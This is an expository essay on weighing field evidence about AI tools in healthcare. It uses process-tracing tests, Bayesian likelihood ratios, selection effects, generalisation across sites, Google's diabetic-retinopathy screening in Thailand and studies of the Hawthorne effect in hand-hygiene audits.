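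A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. Suppose a nurse points at the screen and tells a colleague that the patient can wait because there is no alert. That remark would be surprising if the tool had no influence. But nurses often make such decisions without explaining them aloud, so an observer who hears no such remark has learned little.

Doubly decisive evidence is both certain and unique, like a bank camera's film of the robbers' faces, and it is rare. Straw-in-the-wind evidence, such as a slight rise in average waiting times after the tool arrived, is neither certain nor unique. Van Evera concedes that most of the predictions researchers work with are this weak.

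*Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs 2015) combines case evidence and statistical data in one Bayesian model. Its supplementary materials restate Van Evera's tests as probabilities. In a strict hoop test, the clue has a probability of 1 if the claim is true. In a strict smoking-gun test, the clue has a probability of 0 if the claim is false. Real clues reach neither limit, and neither do the invented values below.

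| Evidence | Probability if claim is true | Probability if claim is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.65 | 0.025 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.01 |
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Triage scene | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.11 |

Even a smoking gun can leave a claim improbable. A likelihood ratio of 30 raises a prior of 2% to just 38%. Humphreys and Jacobs explain that if nearly everyone under observation is innocent, most of the people holding smoking guns will be innocent too. Likewise, someone who was 99% sure of the triage claim should still be 92% sure after their observer fails to see the scene.

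Fairfield and Charman would drop the four categories because evidence differs by degree. They point to a published example of a "smoking gun" that had a 0.2 probability of appearing if the hypothesis was true and 0.05 if it was false, a ratio of 4. They would call evidence "decisive" only at a ratio of about 1,000, which would raise a 2% prior to 95%. The triage scene is modest evidence by that standard.

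The tests also discourage people from rescuing a claim after it fails. If the log does contain an alert, a critic of the tool might say that nurses have learned to ignore its alerts, which may be true but is a new claim. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for evaluators, advises that the bigger such a revision is, the more important it is to derive and test new predictions.

### One scene against a dozen scores

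An accurate test score may be weak evidence for a particular claim. Suppose the triage tool passes a benchmark made from the records of past patients. No nurse takes part in the benchmark, so a tool that leads nurses to delay treatment could pass almost as often as a harmless one. If 80% of harmless tools pass and 67% of harmful ones do, a pass multiplies the odds that the tool is harmless by 1.2.

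Canceling the observer's one scene would take twelve independent passes, since 1.2 to the twelfth power is 8.9. But twelve benchmarks are unlikely to be independent if they draw on similar patients and test the same model. Fairfield and Charman insist that researchers judge each piece of evidence in light of what they have already counted. An informant who confirms a newspaper story, for example, may have read it. If every pass after the first had a ratio of only 1.02, the twelve together would have a ratio of about 1.5 and would lower the belief in the triage claim from 16% to 11%.

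Observing a mechanism can produce a higher likelihood ratio because the observer sees several linked steps. The nurse looks at the screen, remarks on the missing alert and moves the patient down the list. If the tool is responsible, each step makes sense given the one before. A staff shortage could also explain the patient's wait, but not the nurse's remark. Details that are equally likely under both explanations don't change the ratio, however vivid they are.

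Quantitative data can be just as diagnostic as field notes. If the hospital switched the tool on and off at random and recorded thousands of waiting times, the ratio could be far higher than 9. Either kind of evidence is strong when the rival claims predict different results.

### When somebody goes looking for trouble

The ratio of 9 assumes that the observer went to one site and would have reported whatever happened there. Suppose instead that a campaigner searched 20 sites for trouble and wrote up a scene from one of them. The evidence is now that at least one site in 20 produced such a scene. If the tool has no general problem and the sites are independent, the chance of this is

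1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

If the tool does have the problem, the chance is very close to 1. The ratio falls to 1 / 0.88, or about 1.1, and the belief rises from 2% to only 2.3%, even though the field notes could be identical in both cases.

| Sites searched | Chance of at least one scene without a general problem | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 16% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.2 | 9.6% |
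| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 | 2.3% |

Selection works in favour of a tool in the same way. If a supplier visits 20 sites and describes one where nothing went wrong, the likelihood ratio in favour of the tool being harmless is about 1.1, because even a tool with the general problem would produce at least one such site 88% of the time.

Choosing episodes within a site has a similar effect. Suppose each shift at a site where the tool has no general problem has a 1% chance of producing a scene like this by coincidence. An observer who watches ten shifts has about a 10% chance of seeing one, which matches the safety officer's figure. Over 100 shifts the chance is 63%, so the ratio cannot be higher than 1.6. Long fieldwork helps an observer understand the work, but it also makes them more likely to see a striking coincidence.

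A scene that is rare at sites without the general problem keeps more of its evidential weight when someone has searched for it. If such a site would produce the scene with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, a search of 20 sites would find one only 18% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would still be about 5. Selection also doesn't weaken the claim that the event happened, so the nurses' delay of that patient is still established however many sites the campaigner visited first.

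A report on all 20 sites would be far more informative than the scene alone. Each site with the scene multiplies the odds by 9, and each site without it divides them by 9. If the scene occurs at one of two sites, the belief stays at 2%. If it occurs at only one of 20, the claim that the tool usually causes delays at sites of this kind is almost certainly false. A narrower claim might still be true, such as that the tool causes delays at the one site where the observer saw them.

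A field report should therefore state how its author chose the site and episodes, how many others the author examined, and what happened in those. Fairfield and Charman's formulation leads to the same rule, because they treat the fact that the researcher came to observe something as part of the evidence. Moore and colleagues met much of this requirement by explaining how they found their 19 chatbot users and which logs they discarded.

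Readers also need to know how the sites came to use the system. *Mixing methods*, an online chapter by Humphreys and Jacobs, models a researcher looking for an intermediate step between a cause and an outcome. If the researcher knows that the cause was assigned at random, the probability that it produced the outcome is 81% before the search, rising to 83% if the step is present and falling to 53% if it is missing. Without that knowledge, finding or missing the step barely changes the probability. For example, hospitals might buy a triage tool because their emergency departments are already slow. Delays when the tool gave no alert would then be common even if the tool had no effect.

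When a report's author does not explain how they chose the site, a decision-maker can send an observer to another site chosen at random. Seeing the same scene there would have the full likelihood ratio of 9, however the first report came about.

### Invented probabilities

The obvious objection is that nobody measured the 2%, the 0.9 or the 0.1. Fairfield and Charman admit that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness. Zaks (2020) complains in *Updating Bayesian(s)* that the method's advocates give too little guidance on applying it and too few warnings about its pitfalls.

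In a follow-up, Zaks tried the method on an imaginary murder with two suspects and three clues: a car near the scene, a restaurant receipt and a voicemail. Zaks gave equal priors to the first man acting alone, the second man acting alone, and the two conspiring. The method produced a 92% probability of conspiracy, although no evidence connected the two men. Zaks concludes that the method can produce very high confidence from very thin evidence.

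Much of the error in this example comes from the equal priors. Most people would think a conspiracy much less likely than a lone killer before seeing any clues. If the conspiracy were 20 times less likely at the start than the first man acting alone, Zaks's own likelihoods would make the lone killer the leading explanation, at about 62%. The reply shows what went wrong, but a researcher in a real case may still not notice a bad prior.

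Defenders of the method do not claim that the numbers are exact. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, their reply to Zaks, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield are much more positive about what Bayesian reasoning can do for qualitative research. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) reports Humphreys's remark that the analysis exposes judgements researchers had to make anyway. A manager who decides that the triage report proves nothing has also estimated how likely the scene would be if there were no general problem, but has not told anyone the estimate.

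Fairfield and Charman suggest that authors either report likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors, or repeat the calculation with several priors. The second approach gives the following beliefs for the triage scene.

| Starting belief | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 9 | Ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.3% | 13% |
| 2% | 5.8% | 16% | 38% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 77% |

The spread is too wide to treat 16% as a measurement. But some conclusions hold across the whole table. For example, the ratio of 1.1 from the 20-site search hardly changes any of the priors. The numbers are more useful for comparing pieces of evidence and finding where two people disagree than for producing a final probability.

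People can also choose numbers that favour what they already believe. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, describes several ways evaluators fall into confirmation bias and conservatism. One precaution is to have a supporter and a critic of the system each write down their probabilities before the fieldwork starts.

### Meanings and scores

Many interpretive researchers object to calculating how much a field finding should change a belief. In their view, ethnographers explain what an act means to the people involved, and a meaning is not a quantity. In Geertz's example, one boy's involuntary twitch looks identical to another boy's wink, so an observer needs to know the context to tell them apart. Similarly, "The nurses waited because the tool stayed silent" is already an interpretation, and the observer had to understand the ward to reach it. The calculation starts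 only after the observer has made that interpretation, so it cannot correct a misreading.

The safety officer can treat the observer's interpretation as evidence, though no formula can replace it. The officer can ask how likely this observer, after so many weeks on the ward, would be to give this account if the tool had no general problem. The officer can also consider other interpretations. For example, the nurses may have been deferring to a senior colleague and mentioned the tool as a polite excuse. Watching what the nurses do when that colleague is away could help the observer tell which reading is right.

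The objection has more force when fieldwork produces an idea that nobody had considered, because a likelihood ratio only compares claims that have already been proposed. Fairfield and Charman accept that a new hypothesis requires the analyst to start again with new priors. For example, an ethnographer might discover that nurses have quietly stopped taking some measurements because the tool never reacts to them. This gives the safety officer a new question, and no likelihood ratio for the old claim reflects the value of having it.

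### Keynes on the weight of evidence

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance of favourable and unfavourable evidence, from what he called its weight, which depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but in Keynes's view it always adds weight. Keynes's weight differs from evidential weight as defined earlier, which is how far a finding should change a belief.

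Keynes compared an urn known to contain equal numbers of black and white balls with one whose proportions are unknown. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but there is more evidence for that figure with the first urn. Drawing a white ball and putting it back therefore leaves the probability of white on the next draw at one half for the first urn, but raises it to two thirds for the second, assuming all proportions were equally likely at the start.

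The triage calculation treats a belief of 16% the same whether it comes from one scene at one site or from years of mixed results at dozens of sites. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's suggestion of using the imprecision of a probability to measure Keynes's weight. The safety officer could apply this idea by reporting a range. After one scene, the officer might be able to say only that the probability lies between 1.5% and 77%, as in the table of priors and ratios. Data from dozens of sites might narrow the range to between 12% and 20%.

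*Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* cites Jochen Runde's argument that new evidence doesn't always add weight, because it can reveal that we know less than we thought. Evidence of selective reporting can do this. An officer who learns that the triage scene came out of a search of unknown size has gained a relevant fact, but should now give a wider range.

Keynes doubted that his idea had much practical significance. He thought that when knowledge is slight and easy to increase, the best course is often to learn more before acting, but he could find no principle for deciding when to stop. In the triage case, the officer can work out how another visit would change the belief. If the first site was not found through a search, visiting a second site chosen at random would raise the belief to 62% if the scene recurred and return it to 2% if it did not.

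## Whether a finding from one site holds at another

A safety officer who sends observers to two emergency departments usually wants to learn about departments that nobody will visit. Generalising means applying findings from studied sites to unstudied ones. Researchers justify this in different ways, and many of their disagreements about small samples arise because each side has a different kind of generalisation in mind.

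### Kinds of generalisation

Statistical generalisation uses a sample to estimate a quantity in a population. It requires a defined population, a random sample from it, and enough cases for a precise estimate. A larger sample improves the estimate only for the population it comes from. In a British evaluation, researchers tested eight AI systems on more than 200,000 eye-screening visits by people with diabetes, according to The New Indian Express's *Bengaluru med-tech firm’s AI system demonstrates high accuracy*. Chance can hardly distort an average over so many visits. But a country with different cameras and patients is a different population, and another 200,000 British visits would not make the estimate more accurate there.

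A researcher who generalises through theory explains why something happened at one site and expects it wherever the same causes are present. For example, the delay at the children's hospital is likely at any hospital with a rule that stops staff from entering orders before a child arrives. This conclusion does not require a sample of hospitals, but it does not show how many hospitals have the rule.

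Transferability is the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in another, judged by comparing the two. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, who popularised the term in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), were sceptical of general laws about social life. In their approach, the researcher describes the studied site in detail, and a reader who knows the second site decides whether the two are similar enough. This division of labour is sensible, since an ethnographer cannot know every clinic where a manager might read the report. But two clinics can be alike in size, staff and patients when only one has an internet connection that can send large photographs. The reader needs some idea of the mechanism behind the finding to know which similarities matter, so judgements of transferability depend on theory more than Lincoln and Guba's approach suggests.

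The sociologist Malcolm Williams argued in *Interpretivism and Generalisation* (2000) that interpretive researchers generalise all the time, whether or not they admit it. He called their usual claims *moderatum* generalisations. These are modest claims that some features of a site belong to a recognisable wider pattern, and later evidence may correct them. For example, "Busy clinics tend to take some bad photographs" is vaguer than a survey estimate, but a manager can still use it for planning.

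### Thirty-five interviews are not a small survey

In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba argued that all good social research, with or without numbers, follows the same logic of inference. On this view, an ethnographer has the same problems as a survey researcher, bias and too few observations, and should look for similar remedies. For a study of one community, they suggest choosing a place that represents the country well, checking with residents or newspapers that it is not unusual, and spending weeks there to collect more observations.

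Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, argues that ethnographers who follow such advice imitate statistical methods without gaining what makes them work. He invents a student, Jane, who wants to know what working-class African Americans think about immigration. Her adviser tells her to pick 100 people at random from a telephone directory. Sixty hang up, 40 agree to talk, and 35 of them complete a two-hour interview. Jane believes her findings apply to the black working class in general because she selected people at random.

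Jane knows nothing about the 65 people she did not interview, who may be less friendly and may think differently about strangers. If 21 of her 35 respondents (60%) favour a reform, the share among the original 100 could be anywhere from 21%, if the other 65 all oppose it, to 86%, if they all support it.

Her sample would be too small even if nobody had refused. To estimate a share p to within a margin C at 95% confidence, a researcher needs

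n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / C²

respondents. With p at 0.5, the most cautious assumption, and C at 0.05, Small gets 385. Solving the same formula for C with 35 respondents gives a margin of about 17 percentage points. This is for one yes-or-no question, whereas Jane wants to know how attitudes, experiences and family origins are related, which would take far more people.

Choosing an "average" case does not make its findings generalize. Small imagines interviewing a typical American, a married 36-year-old woman with a high school education and median earnings, about Turkey's admission to the European Union. Another 200 hours of conversation with her would not reveal what Americans think about the issue. Similarly, a researcher who spends months in one typical clinic can learn a great deal about that clinic but cannot estimate what is true of clinics in general.

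The quantitative critics have a better case than Jane's adviser makes for them. King, Keohane and Verba warn about the limits of random selection when cases are few, and Small concedes that the passage he quotes does not do their book justice. The critics' more important point is that the choice of cases can produce the result. Small cites Alejandro Portes and colleagues, who complained that case studies of migrants who stay active in their home countries described these migrants in detail but contained little about migrants who do not, so nobody could tell how the two groups differed. An ethnographer who visits only clinics where an AI tool has failed has the same problem, and using a different vocabulary from the statisticians does not solve it. Small also acknowledges that readers of a study of one poor neighbourhood expect to learn about others. An author who writes for such readers should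 give them some reason to think the findings apply elsewhere.

In small studies, random selection also prevents a supplier or a campaigner from choosing a convenient site, as in the triage example. Small's argument leaves out this benefit, which is lost if sites can refuse to take part, as most of Jane's 100 people did.

### Small's two alternatives

For research at a single site, Small draws on the extended case method, which anthropologists in Manchester developed. In Clyde Mitchell's version, the researcher follows the same people through a series of events to find out how one leads to the next. Mitchell distinguished statistical inference, about how common certain characteristics are in a population, from logical inference, about why those characteristics go together.

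Small illustrates the difference with another invented student, Bill, who studies one poor neighbourhood. If Bill sees people using cocaine in public, he has no grounds for expecting this in the average poor neighbourhood. But if he notices that after a crime some residents withdraw into their homes while others organise, and that the organisers have relatives nearby and come from families who helped to create the community centre, he can propose that people's response to crime depends on their attachment to the area. Small recommends hypotheses of the form "When X occurs, whether Y will follow depends on W". Bill would still have to test his hypothesis elsewhere, because his single case can establish only that such a process exists.

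Small suggests that interviewers instead use sequential interviewing, which he bases on Robert Yin's work on case studies. Jane would treat each person as a separate case rather than as part of a sample of 35. If the first person says she is hostile to immigrants because they discriminated against her when she was a child, Jane would look for people who had that experience and people who didn't, and refine her questions each time. She would stop at saturation, when further interviews add almost nothing. Small's team reached saturation after a few dozen interviews with mothers at New York daycare centres, having found six or seven ways the mothers made friends there.

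Sequential interviewing partly addresses the complaint of Portes and colleagues, because it requires the researcher to look for people who lack the supposed cause. But saturation can come too early. A set of 35 random interviews has about a 50% chance of missing a cause that affects one person in 50, and a researcher who chooses each person based on an existing theory may be even less likely to find it.

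For deployment decisions, each side is right about a different kind of claim. King, Keohane and Verba's standards apply when a regulator wants to know what share of clinics has a problem, and logical inference cannot supply that number. When a hospital wants to know whether it will have the problem, Small's "depends on W" is more useful, if somebody can identify W.

### What else must be in place

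The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the term "support factors" for the other things that must be in place for a cause to produce its effect. A lit match starts a fire only if there is oxygen and something dry to burn. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss an experiment in Tennessee in which smaller classes improved pupils' results. California then reduced class sizes statewide, with disappointing results. The Tennessee finding was sound, but it depended on support factors that California lacked. Tennessee had enough qualified teachers and classrooms for its experiment, while California had to find thousands of both at short notice.

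Harms have support factors too. Suppose a tool causes delays only at clinics with three conditions: poor lighting, a slow connection and no specialist nearby. If each condition is present at 70% of clinics, and the three are independent, the share of clinics with all of them is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

The conditions are unlikely to be independent, because a poor clinic tends to have both bad rooms and a bad network. Depending on how the conditions overlap, the share of clinics that meet all three could be as low as 10% or as high as 70%, even if a regulator knows how common each one is. A clinic manager, however, can check all three at their own clinic in an afternoon.

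The list of support factors may also be incomplete. In *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously*, Hertog (2021) notes that a cause with a precisely measured average effect can still have a strong effect in one case and none in another. More years of schooling may raise economic growth in most countries but do less in a country where academic training undermines a productive tradition of craftsmanship. A researcher can correctly identify a mechanism in one case and wrongly attribute it to all the others, or study a case where the mechanism happens to be weak and conclude that it does not exist. Hertog shows that choosing a "typical" case prevents neither error, and recommends comparing pairs of cases instead. For an AI tool, a useful pair would be two clinics that have the same software and similar staff but different lighting.

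### Two studies of eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening system in Thailand is a good test of these ideas because researchers observed nurses using it while a trial measured its accuracy. The system checks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and only 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those patients every year. Without the system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. Results usually took one or two weeks but could take up to ten. The AI could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

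For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Emma Beede, a researcher at Google, writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the team regularly visited the clinics, in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, over eight months.

The system rejected any photograph below a set quality standard, because a blur or a dark patch might hide signs of disease. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images that they believed showed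 healthy eyes.

Slow connections caused further delays because the system sent each photograph to remote servers for analysis. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in the first two hours.

The researchers also found benefits. Nurses could identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner. Several hoped the system would help them persuade doctors who dismissed their readings. One nurse told Beede and colleagues, "They don’t believe us." Google employed Beede and had little reason to invent unfavourable findings, so readers can give those somewhat more weight than the favourable ones.

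*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which ran at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. The trial screened 7,940 patients for inclusion and analysed 7,651. The AI read each patient's photographs on the spot, and regional retina specialists then read them again as a safety check. A separate panel of specialists provided the reference standard.

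| Vision-threatening disease | AI system | Specialist over-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cases detected) | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| 95% confidence interval | 87.1–95.0% | 79.4–90.0% |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom the reader cleared) | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The AI missed about 9 of every 100 patients with vision-threatening disease and the specialists missed about 15, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Their false alarm rates were almost the same.

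These results are strong evidence about how accurately the system read photographs at the nine sites, but weaker evidence about Thai clinics in general. The clustering formula for many observations at few sites applies here too. If the correlation between patients at the same site were just 0.01, the 7,651 patients would provide about as much information about clinics in general as 806 independent patients.

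The trial also excluded people if staff could not photograph either eye. The 2,412 referrals, 31.5% of the patients, include people with signs of disease, people with poor eyesight and people whose photographs were ungradable. The total therefore does not show how many patients had to travel because of a bad photograph, one of the nurses' main complaints.

Yuan and Lee (2022) identify another limit in their commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*. The specialists who checked the AI's readings in the trial are not the people who normally grade images in Thailand's screening programme. A programme that kept its usual graders as the safety check might get different results. They also describe several supposed benefits, such as more patients attending follow-up appointments, as "implied but unproven".

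Beede reports that the fieldwork led the team to amend the research protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's medical records, instead of referring every such patient automatically. This reduced unnecessary journeys, but the improvement depends on having those specialists. A country that installs the same software without them should expect patients to make unnecessary journeys again.

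### Which findings apply elsewhere

The most general lesson from the Thai fieldwork is that patients go without a result when a strict quality cut-off rejects poor photographs. The same thing could happen in any country, but the exact share of rejected images depends on the rooms, cameras and nurses at those 11 clinics.

| Finding in Thailand | Conditions that produce it | Where else to expect it |
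|---|---|---|
| Some patients get no result | Strict quality cut-off, poor photographs | Any screening site with both |
| More than a fifth of images rejected | That cut-off in those rooms, with those cameras and nurses | No reason to expect the same share elsewhere |
| Queues during uploads | Remote processing, slow connection | Sites with both, but not where the software runs on a local machine |
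| Unnecessary journeys | Automatic referral of ungradable images, distant specialist | Sites that keep the automatic rule |
| Nurses want proof for doctors | Doctors who dismiss nurses' readings | Clinics with a similar hierarchy |
| 91.4% sensitivity | The model, the cameras and the mix of patients | Similar sites, after a local check |

A pilot in New Zealand provides a partial test. In *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), Dobson, Jin and Whittaker describe a project that took mobile retinal cameras to seven primary care practices serving Pacific communities. Lay health workers learned to take the photographs, and the team tested two commercial AI tools. As in Thailand, the AI could not use low-quality images, and some patients might have to come back. The lay workers found the early days highly stressful and needed several weeks of on-site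 support.

The New Zealand pilot used different software and different staff in a much richer country, so it is good evidence that the problem is not specific to Google's system or to Thai clinics. But the causes differed somewhat. Thai nurses struggled with dim rooms and long queues, while the New Zealand workers were still learning to use the cameras and position patients. The general claim about cut-offs and poor photographs holds in both countries, but poor lighting may not be the cause in both. New Zealand managers who read only the Thai report and bought better lamps would have addressed the wrong cause. The New Zealand evidence is also less direct, because it comes from problems that the project team brought to its steering group over 18 months rather than from sustained observation.

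Other problems were specific to New Zealand, and fieldwork in Thailand would not have revealed them. Old hospital software could not share images between services, and staff had to enter recall appointments by hand. The country also grades retinopathy on its own scale, which does not match the American and British standards behind most commercial tools. Dobson and colleagues warn that a pilot that succeeds in one district may not be feasible in another, because districts use different computer systems.

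Cameras can vary even within one country's programme. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* examined images from Thailand's national screening programme and reports that the programme used at least seven camera models, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. A clinic with a 2-megapixel camera may not get the trial's results, even if it is in the same province as one of the nine sites.

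Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, attributes the failures of the system in Thailand to a poor understanding of the clinics' existing workflows, and argues that fieldwork would have helped more before deployment. This is persuasive for the problems with lighting and internet connections, which a visitor could have noticed before Google built anything. It is less persuasive for the arguments over rejected images, because nurses could not have disagreed with the system before it was in use.

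### What became of the programme

The programme continued after both studies. Google announced in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* that it was licensing the model to three partners in India and Thailand. The partners aimed to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, but still had to obtain local regulatory approval. By then, the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. In February 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy* (Wang, 2025) put the Thai share at about 1 million screenings and named the Thai company Perceptra as the licensed partner.

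These targets are not evidence that the system works well in ordinary clinics. Perceptra has since grown quickly in chest X-ray screening, and in August 2026 it reported that more than 630 Thai hospitals were using its X-ray system (Perceptra, 2026). That number does not show how many clinics use the eye-screening model or how many photographs the model rejects.

A larger planned study could help answer the second question. Rajavithi Hospital's *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand* would compare AI screening with screening by health workers among 34,500 patients in 13 health districts, and would also measure patient and staff satisfaction. The registry lists the study as not yet enrolling, though such entries are often out of date. Thirteen districts would cover far more of the country's variety than two provinces. But unless the researchers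 record lighting, connection speed and camera type at each site, they may not learn why any differences in results occur.

There is now some evidence for one of the benefits that Yuan and Lee called unproven. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reports in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as the comparison group to attend specialist follow-up appointments. An obvious support factor for this effect is a specialist with free appointments, and Thailand has a shortage of retinal specialists, which is a reason to check the result there before relying on it.

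### Findings that outlast a model version

Developers often replace AI models within months, while a careful field study can take longer than that to publish. A supplier can therefore respond to almost any critical report by saying that it describes an old version, and sometimes this objection is valid. An update changes some of the conditions behind a finding but not others, so generalising from one version to the next is much like generalising from one clinic to another.

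Findings about the model's own behaviour go out of date fastest. If a new version can read darker photographs, it will reject a smaller share, and the old figure of more than a fifth will be useless as a forecast. The sensitivity of 91.4% goes out of date just as quickly, because a model that accepts worse photographs may also miss more disease. A buyer who dismisses the old rejection rate for this reason therefore cannot rely on the old sensitivity.

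Workload usually changes more slowly, because a software update does not increase the number of retinal specialists. If the update allows nurses to screen more people, it may even lengthen the queue for treatment, and Dobson and colleagues advise planners to make sure in advance that services can treat the additional cases screening finds. Incentives also last, because a software update does not change them. A target of screening 60% of patients rewards a clinic for the number of people it photographs, whatever happens to them afterwards, until the ministry changes the target.

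Relations of authority also tend to stay the same when a model is updated. The Thai nurses wanted the AI's support because doctors did not trust their judgement, and ethnographers found nurses managing similar tensions with doctors over Sepsis Watch, an American hospital's tool for predicting sepsis. A more accurate model does not change who outranks whom, but it could change how people use their rank. For example, doctors might come to trust the AI so much that they stop listening to a nurse who disagrees with it. A finding about authority therefore helps more in predicting where the next problem will arise than what form it will take.

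The difference in lifespan can be large. If each update has a 20% chance of removing a condition a finding depends on, the chance that the finding still holds after five updates is 0.8^5, or 33%. If the chance per update is 2%, the figure is 90%. Nobody has measured these rates, but the example shows why two findings in the same report can deserve very different treatment a year later. The 19 chatbot logs, for example, mostly record how the retired GPT-4o behaved. The Thai field notes are older, but much of what they record is about clinics, which change slowly.

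The problem of rejected photographs falls between these extremes. New Zealand's pilot used different tools and had the same problem six years after Beede and colleagues published their study, so the problem has outlasted at least one generation of software. Better models could still end it. Managers can also reduce its effects without a new model, as Google's researchers did when they changed the referral rule.

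After an update, a clinic can therefore recheck the earlier findings without repeating eight months of fieldwork. It can count the rejected images for a week, time the uploads, and ask the nurses what they now do when the system rejects a photograph. If the new version has changed the nurses' tasks, for example by booking appointments as well as reading images, the clinic needs new fieldwork because the earlier observations were of a different job.

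## How being observed changes what is found

When a clinic sends a researcher to recheck an old finding, the presence of a stranger may change how the staff work. A nurse who normally gives up on a rejected photograph may retake it while the researcher stands beside her. Visiting more clinics does not correct this, because nurses there may do the same.

People use "observer effect" for three different things. In the strict sense, it is a change in behaviour caused by being observed, as when a doctor washes her hands because she has noticed an auditor.

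An observer can also alter the work itself. Google's researchers in Thailand changed the referral rule, so anyone who studied those clinics afterwards studied a different procedure. *Using Qualitative Methods to Understand the Interconnections Between Cities and Health* cites the view that no observer can avoid this completely, because the observer always helps produce the scene.

Finally, an observer's standpoint affects what they notice. A nurse watching a ward might spot a skipped check that a software engineer would miss, while the engineer might recognise that a slow server is causing a queue. Insiders do not always have the better view, and *On the Outside Looking In* argues that in repressive countries many of their supposed advantages turn into disadvantages.

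These problems need different remedies. A longer stay may make staff less self-conscious, but it also gives the observer more opportunities to alter the work, and the findings still depend on one person's observations.

### How much people change when watched

The observer effect is often called the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric telephone factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1933, output there rose among a group of workers whom managers supervised closely as part of a research programme. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 studies designed to measure such an effect, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve gave statistically significant evidence of some effect, and five clearly showed none.

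In eight of the studies, researchers watched people or made them aware that they were being studied. The pooled odds ratio was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.41). If unobserved staff follow a rule 55% of the time, the average effect would raise that to about 60%.

McCambridge and colleagues warn against relying on this average because the studies differed so much. Four observational studies of health workers gave a larger pooled odds ratio of 1.29, but three studies of health professionals with control groups found no effect. McCambridge and colleagues doubt there is a single Hawthorne effect, and think the size of any effect depends on the task and the setting.

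Hospitals audit hand hygiene so often that researchers can measure the effect of being observed there in detail. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared observations by 38 open observers with those by 93 covert ones, mostly medical students on their normal rounds, at a hospital in Taiwan. It matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, time and place. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the required occasions when observed openly and on 55% when observed covertly.

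The gap between open and covert audits was 30 percentage points among nurses but 11 among physicians. In the open audits, nurses looked more careful than physicians, at 84% compared with 68%. In the covert audits, nurses were at 54% and physicians at 57%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Being observed can affect groups differently, and so create a difference between them that does not exist in ordinary work.

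Some of the gap may come from differences between the open and covert observers. Most of the open observers were nurses, who may have judged other nurses generously, while the covert observers had to memorise what they saw and write it down later.

Electronic records avoid this problem. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) tracked the use of soap and hand-rub dispensers and the movements of auditors in two hospital units for eight months. Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight about two and a half times as often as those out of sight at the same moment. The rate was still low in the minutes before the auditors arrived, so the auditors had not simply come at busy times. Use inside patients' rooms did not change significantly.

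In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found a similar increase on two transplant wards, which disappeared within about an hour of the auditor leaving. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study in a São Paulo intensive care unit, an electronic system recorded 70.6% compliance when human observers were present and 40.3% when they were not. The second figure covers all hours of the day and night, so the observers' presence may not account for the whole difference.

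*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) is the most recent study. A student openly watched staff in a German intensive care unit for ten sessions while hand antiseptic dispensers electronically recorded every use. Use returned to its usual level as soon as each session ended. The student recorded 70% compliance, which Rahe and colleagues reduced by 24% to estimate unobserved compliance at about 53%. But the dispenser usage rate was a third lower without observation (2.6) than with it (3.9), which would put unobserved compliance at about 47%.

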